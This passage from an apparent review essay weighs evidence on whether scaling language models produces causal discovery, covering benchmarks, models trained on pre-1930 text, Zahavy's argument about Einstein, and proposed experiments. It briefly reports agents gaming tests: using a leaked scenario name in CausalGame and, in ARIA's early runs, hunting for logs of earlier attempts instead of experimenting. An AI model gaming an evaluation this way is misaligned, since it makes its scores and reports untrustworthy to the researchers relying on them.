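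*CausalGame* also had other language models grade each agent's written explanation. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning, which may be partly because the reports were short. Still, among designs that kept 75% to 85% of drones alive during exploration, those with a correct causal explanation did 3 points better in the final test, while the others did 4.5 points worse. Agents also abandoned good designs. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 found that a weakly protected antenna gave 70% survival, then submitted a design with twice the protection.

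In early runs, the game's software revealed the name of the scenario, which hinted at the hidden mechanism. Agents that used the name kept an average of 18.5 percentage points more of their drones alive. The researchers removed the name before collecting their main results.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a similar problem. The output of a greenhouse, data centre or other system has fallen, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls will restore it. The researchers assign each control's effect at random, so knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help. The agent must recover at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause correctly.

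GPT-6 Astra met both conditions in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. No model with downloadable weights reached 4%. Both GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the helpful direction in about 90% of cases, but they tried a combination and dose that worked in only about half of their investigations. They did worst on cases with two separate causes and cases where a treatment helped one group and harmed another, and no model repaired more than 6% of either kind.

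A simple script repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which repaired 53%. The script measured each system once, ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the output, and tested them in that order, but its explanations were poor. Correlations are useful for choosing which experiments to run, but they can't replace the experiments.

These two studies compare models with simple programs and with the best possible result, so they don't show how well a person would do with 200 drones or 15 experiments. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* tested both people and models on its puzzles, and the best human explorers beat the models on rules that needed two causes together. In *ACED*, GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of the systems in which two controls work mainly in combination, but the tasks are too different to tell whether it would match people on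 the puzzles.

The software around a model also affects its score, even when the model itself stays the same. In a second part of *ACED*, agents answer specific causal questions within four turns. GPT-6 Astra scored 77% when it could write code in a single loop and 41% when the software divided the work into stages. On a larger set of the same tasks, models guessing from the text of the questions, without any data, scored between 38% and 58%. In the repair task, giving GPT-6 Astra its full history instead of only its own notes raised its success rate from 41% to 56%.

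### Which abilities have improved

Models have become so good at naming familiar causes that the older tests can hardly measure further progress. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 99% on COPA. Scores were lower in a study that used recent news, but the models it tested date from 2023 and 2024.

Models have also improved at calculating with stated rules. The code questions are better evidence of this than CLadder because they require a model to produce an answer instead of choosing yes or no, and because the gap between ordinary and reasoning models is too large to be explained by lucky guesses. Newer models are also better at analysing causal data. On *CausalDS* (2026), a test for data-science agents, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5.

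Progress at choosing experiments is harder to judge because older models haven't taken the same tests. *ACED* found a large gap between GPT-6 Astra and weaker current models, but it did not test GPT-4o or any other model of its generation on the repair task. On the easier questions it was given, GPT-4o scored at most 44%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94%.

Models show much less sign of progress on three other kinds of task. Even the newest models do badly on problems with two separate causes and often fail to explain why a repair works. On recognising when the evidence can't settle a question, Chang's results point more to a change in how models hedge than to a steady gain or loss.

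The evidence that size itself produced the improvements is weak. The Qwen2.5 comparisons show a modest benefit from size, and training a model to reason without changing its size made a much larger difference. None of these studies compares base models of several sizes trained on the same text, so they can't show how well models could do with pretraining alone.

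## Experiments that could decide the question

A result can decide between two positions only if one of them ruled it out beforehand. If critics can dismiss every success as repetition of the training data, and defenders can blame every failure on a model that was still too small, no experiment can settle the question.

### Saying in advance what would count as failure

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) splits the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that loss falls along a power law as computation grows. A curve that flattened early would refute this part, but the curve matters only if it is connected to what models can do. The second is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. The paper argues that no result could refute this part, because supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when.

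They trace the second part to the argument about compression, and to an assumption that the simplest summary of the data simulates the physical process behind it. But in learning theory, "simple" refers to how few patterns a family of formulas can fit, which has nothing to do with physics. Even a family with few parameters may not be simple in this sense. The formula sin(ωx) has one adjustable number, yet with the right ω, its sign can match any pattern of pluses and minuses on any number of suitably chosen points.

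Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to register their predictions before training a model, and to use several scoring rules. Defenders have since done part of this. When OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in November 2026, he named the range in which he expects further transformative abilities, but he did not say what those abilities would be.

Many critics are just as vague when they say that a model can't have a truly new idea. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) goes further and derives formal limits that are supposed to make some scientific failures inevitable. It defines the reach of the training data as the set of input and output pairs with non-zero probability under "a suitable topology", which is a rule for what counts as close. The limits don't rule out anything definite until someone specifies that rule, because a strict rule would put any sentence nobody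 has written before outside the set, while a loose one would leave almost nothing outside it.

### The relativity test

Demis Hassabis proposed testing whether an AI system could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity as curved space and time that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that he would train the system only on knowledge available up to 1911.

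Supporters of the idea have since published a protocol. A committee picks a historical breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance which one, and assembles everything known before it. The testers may tell the system which problems troubled scientists at the time, but must not highlight the clues that mattered in hindsight. The system can also ask for experiments, and a team of experts supplies the results if people of the period had them or could have obtained them. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

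Because the system can request experiments, this tests causal discovery as well as reading, which makes it relevant to the dispute. But if the system learned to choose experiments through reinforcement learning, a pass wouldn't show that pretraining alone is enough. A base model would have to pass to show that.

A pass would refute the claim that a system trained on existing text can't produce a new explanation. A failure would show little, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, and we don't conclude that they lacked intelligence.

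A 1911 cutoff for the training data is also too late. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that in 1907, while writing a review of relativity, Einstein had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable and published the idea in that review, so a model trained on a good collection of physics up to 1911 could have read it there. What remained was mostly finding the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915. A test of whether a model can have the idea itself should use only data from before 1907.

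### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have built models for this kind of test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' breakthroughs in science?"; Zhang, 2026) summarises a Nature article about them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then described physical findings to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained that effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets. Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's proposal.

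Most of the model's answers were failures that imitated old physics writing. One good phrase among many bad ones is weak evidence, especially when the person picking it out already knows the right answer. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift accelerating through space, which contains the main idea of general relativity, but the model still made no progress.

The scores that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report for such models suggest why. They trained their own, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens and compared it with others, including Hla's, which they call GPT-1900, and talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff. One test was ARC-Challenge, a set of harder multiple-choice questions from school science, on which guessing gives about 25%. The other asked about historical events from before each model's own cutoff:

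| Model | Text up to | Parameters | School science | Past events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 24% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 28% | 6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 28% | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 52% | not tested |

The science scores are for base models, and the recall scores are for versions fine-tuned to answer questions. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on school science, so its failure to discover quantum theory is not evidence about what a capable text predictor could do.

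Some of the gap comes from the language of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which still left it 14 points ahead.

### Learning to program from pre-1931 text

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the model described in *Introducing talkie* (2026) on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They suggest asking such models for inventions that came after their training text, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. So far they have reported a more modest test, which measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. This measure rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s,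 then levelled off.

Their programming experiment is more useful here because it varies scale. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture, one of each pair on pre-1931 text and the other on the modern web. Each model saw a few Python functions and then had 100 attempts at each new problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than the others, which had seen code in training, but improved slowly and steadily with more training computation.

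Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that makes the right change only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts, so part of the score could be due to luck.

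Still, luck doesn't obviously explain why larger training runs do better. None of these models could have copied the answers from its training text, and the training recipe stayed the same. The trend is therefore modest evidence that scale improves the ability to apply an unfamiliar system of rules. It is unknown whether the trend continues as far as programs that a person would find useful.

### Leaks, shortages and survivors

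The old models are useful because they aren't supposed to have read the answer, but this is hard to guarantee. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to library catalogues, which often date a journal by its first issue. A volume from the 1960s can therefore pass a filter for text before 1914.

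Luo and colleagues found leaks with at most 0.9% of their direct questions about later events, under their looser scoring rule. But a model that recalls only a third of the events before its cutoff could have been trained on text about many later ones without recalling them either. Measuring surprise doesn't settle the matter either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose surprise at historical records climbs gradually, starting before its 1840 cutoff, because the court chronicles in its training text stop in 1820. Other models of older text show a similar rise whether or not their text ends in 1840. A single page of a modern textbook in the training text could be enough to spoil the relativity test.

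Old text is also scarce, and scanning software garbles it. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better scanning tools exist, but they are modern language models, which sometimes insert modern facts. Fine-tuning can also introduce modern knowledge. For example, talkie learned to hold conversations partly from the judgments of a modern Claude model.

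The shortage of text is harder to fix. Training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations (6 × 13 billion × 260 billion), roughly 1/25,000 as many as the largest current runs. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, and planned a GPT-3-level model for the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. With four passes over a trillion tokens and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the best model would have 200 billion parameters and take 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is still about a hundredth of the largest current runs, so a fair trial of today's methods at today's scale may be impossible on old English text.

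The training data also depends on which texts survived. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. Librarians keep what readers continue to value, so a collection can favour ideas that turned out well even if every page in it is old. It will also lack most of the notebooks and letters in which scientists worked through their mistakes. TypewriterLM and talkie were also trained mainly on English text, while Einstein and many of the physicists he was answering wrote in German.

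Using a modern model instead avoids the shortage but brings back the leaks. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a model to ignore everything after some date doesn't reliably work, especially when the later knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues disguise landmark discoveries by rewriting them as puzzles without their technical terms. A model that solves one may have worked it out, or it may still have recognised the discovery.

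### Could any amount of text supply the leap?

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that larger collections of old text wouldn't help. He takes a diagram from one of Einstein's letters, in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms and then deduces consequences that experience can check. His argument runs as follows:

1. The axioms of general relativity can't be deduced, because they are the premises.
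2. They can't be found by generalising from data either, because the data gave no reason to look for them. Newton's theory had almost no errors left to correct.
3. They must therefore come from abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling.
4. Einstein managed this by imagining physical sensations, such as falling or standing in an accelerating lift.
5. A language model has only words, so it is "structurally incapable" of the jump.

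The second step is the strongest. The one known discrepancy with Newton's theory was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun drifted by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory allowed. Mercury travels through about 538 million arcseconds in that time, so a network trained to predict orbits would gain almost no accuracy by replacing Newton's law, just as the network trained on simulated planets would have gained little by going beyond Kepler's ellipses. Astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, to explain the discrepancy, and Zahavy thinks a system built only to compress its data would have done the same.

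Zahavy considers the obvious reply that Einstein could have been compressing theories instead of data. In Newton's physics, it is a coincidence that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Einstein's theory is simpler in that it removes this coincidence. Zahavy answers that the simplicity was visible only at the end, after years of abandoned equations that were more complicated than Newton's. This is a good objection to a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but a much weaker one to a search that keeps several unpromising theories for a while, as physicists do.

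Zahavy's argument also treats the training data as a table of observations. A model trained on the physics literature would have read Maxwell's equations, in which light has a constant speed, alongside Newtonian mechanics, in which it can't. He concedes that a modern system could flag this contradiction as it would flag a bug in a program. The conflict between the two bodies of text was therefore a signal. A model doesn't have to act on it during training, since it can reason about the contradiction afterwards.

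Zahavy's larger concession is that a language model given Einstein's assumptions from 1915 could plausibly derive the rest. In Hla's experiment, the model was given the accelerating lift, which is the step Zahavy considers impossible for a language model. It then failed at the rest, which he considers feasible. It failed because it was weak, so the result doesn't support Zahavy.

The steps about sensation rest mainly on Einstein's account of his own mind. Zahavy acknowledges that other discoveries grew from other convictions, such as Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the sun is central. A sympathetic essay in The Ruffian adds Michael Faraday, whose Christian belief in an orderly creation led him to look for unity between forces. Such convictions guide scientists when the data can't, but people pass them on largely in words, which a language model can read. These examples therefore weaken the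 case that the leap needs a body.

Zahavy also cites the experiment on planetary orbits as evidence that models settle for shortcuts. The experiment's lead author, Keyon Vafa, described the question more narrowly in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* as "have they done it so far?" The result covers only what models have done, so it can't establish what they are structurally unable to do.

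Evidence from 2026 counts against the broad version of the claim, that language models lack any mechanism for abduction. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reports that OpenAI's model can research open historical problems from start to finish, forming its own hypotheses. Proposing an unrecorded event to explain puzzling documents is abduction by Zahavy's definition. It doesn't refute the narrower claim, because it doesn't require new axioms. Nor do the year's mathematical proofs, because the axioms and the goal were given. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment, takes a middle position. According to Zhang, he called an AI's refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, though it still combined ideas already in the literature.

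Zahavy has said that a model trained only on text from before 1907 would not propose that gravity and acceleration are equivalent unless someone prompted it with the thought experiment about a lift. If a model did so without that prompt, he would be wrong.

### Changing only the size

Rediscovering relativity is a dramatic test, but one success or failure can't show how much scale contributes. Measuring that requires testing models that differ in a single respect on many small discoveries.

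Invented worlds avoid leaks because nobody has written about their laws. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five of them for *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five laws unlike those on Earth, and an agent has up to 24 hours to find them with three to six instruments. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three laws in any of the other three worlds.

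ARIA reports a large improvement over six months, but its chart plots scores against release dates. The newer models differ from the older ones in their data, their reinforcement learning and probably their size, so the chart can't show how much each difference contributed. The scoring is also generous, since it counts each model's best run of three and ignores wrong laws. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

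To isolate the effect of scale, a developer would train base models of, say, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters with the same recipe and the same kind of text, using several random seeds for each size. Each model would read records of experiments on an invented system and predict the result of an intervention missing from the records. A score from random guessing on 1,000 yes-or-no questions typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 points, so a five-point rise would be detectable. Some of the questions should be unanswerable, like the one about the three coin models when the records contain only observations, because a high score on those would show that the test was leaking answers.

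Earlier studies have used parts of this design. The Qwen2.5 comparison tested five sizes of one model family, but the developers had already fine-tuned the models. The video game study varied model size and data, but it measured how much the models relied on the screen. Lampinen and colleagues tested models on causal links missing from their training, but only in small artificial worlds.

### Taking the causal statements out

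Developers could test the causal parrots argument by training a model on edited text. They would remove every statement that altitude lowers temperature, but keep the weather reports from mountain towns, the advice to pack warm clothes and all statements about other causes. A causal parrot, which only repeats causal statements from its training text, could then no longer identify altitude as the cause, while a model that infers causes from the rest of the text might still do so.

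A good experiment would remove sentences about several hundred pairs of variables from the training text, then compare the model's answers on those pairs with its answers on similar pairs left intact. A second model, trained on text with the same number of random sentences removed, would show how much of any drop in accuracy came from having less text. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether larger ones recover more of the missing information.

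Causal statements are hard to find because people often express causes without words like "because". For example, "We climbed and put our coats on" comes close to stating a cause. The earlier experiment that filtered medical text shows that large-scale removal is practical, but it removed a whole subject, including its vocabulary and plain facts, so it can't show the effect of removing only causal statements. Models trained on old text are a natural version of the same experiment, since their training data lacks the causes that scientists established later.

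### Reading about experiments or running them

Testing Sutton and Silver's case for learning from experience requires three groups of models with the same architecture and the same budget:

- The first reads only observations of an invented system.
- The second chooses its own experiments and learns from the results.
- The third reads the records of the second group's experiments.

The first and third groups differ in whether their data include interventions. The second and third have the same information and differ only in who chose the experiments. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* made a similar comparison with people.

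A comparison at equal computation has to count the computation used for acting. Training on a token takes six operations per parameter, and writing one takes about two more. A model that writes everything it learns from therefore uses eight operations per parameter for each token, while a model that only reads uses six, so the reading model should get a third more tokens. The experiments themselves also use resources, which in a laboratory would usually matter more than the computation used for writing.

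Existing comparisons cover parts of this. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on records the networks hadn't produced themselves. The studies that compared reinforcement learning with copying a stronger model's solutions didn't match the information each method provided.

### Predictions and what would refute them

Few people in the dispute have made predictions this specific, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments. The relativity column assumes that enough clean text from before 1907 exists.

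| Position | Relativity test | Larger base models on unseen causal structures | Causal statements removed | Own experiments against records of the same ones | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scaling hypothesis (Branwen) | A large enough base model passes | Accuracy keeps rising towards the best possible | Larger models recover more of the missing causes | The gap closes as models grow | Accuracy stays flat over a hundredfold increase in size while loss keeps falling |
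| Scale alone is inefficient | A base model passes only at an impractical cost | Accuracy rises slowly | Larger models recover a little | Own experiments reach the same accuracy with less computation | Pretraining matches every alternative at equal cost |
| Learning requires acting (Sutton, Silver) | A system that only reads fails | Accuracy rises, then levels off | No clear prediction | Own experiments win at every size | Records work as well as own experiments, in large models and over long tasks |
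| *Causal Parrots* | Fails at every size | Accuracy stays at chance | Correct answers about those causes disappear | Records help only with causes they state | Correct answers about causes that no text states |
| Pearl | Fails without an explicit causal model | Fails when models must work from raw records | Correct answers about those causes disappear | Experiments help only a system with a causal model | A text predictor finds new causes from raw data and experiments, without reading what people have concluded |
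| Zahavy | Fails on text alone; may pass with a simulated physical world | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Simulated physical experience helps more than text | A text-only model proposes that gravity and acceleration are equivalent |
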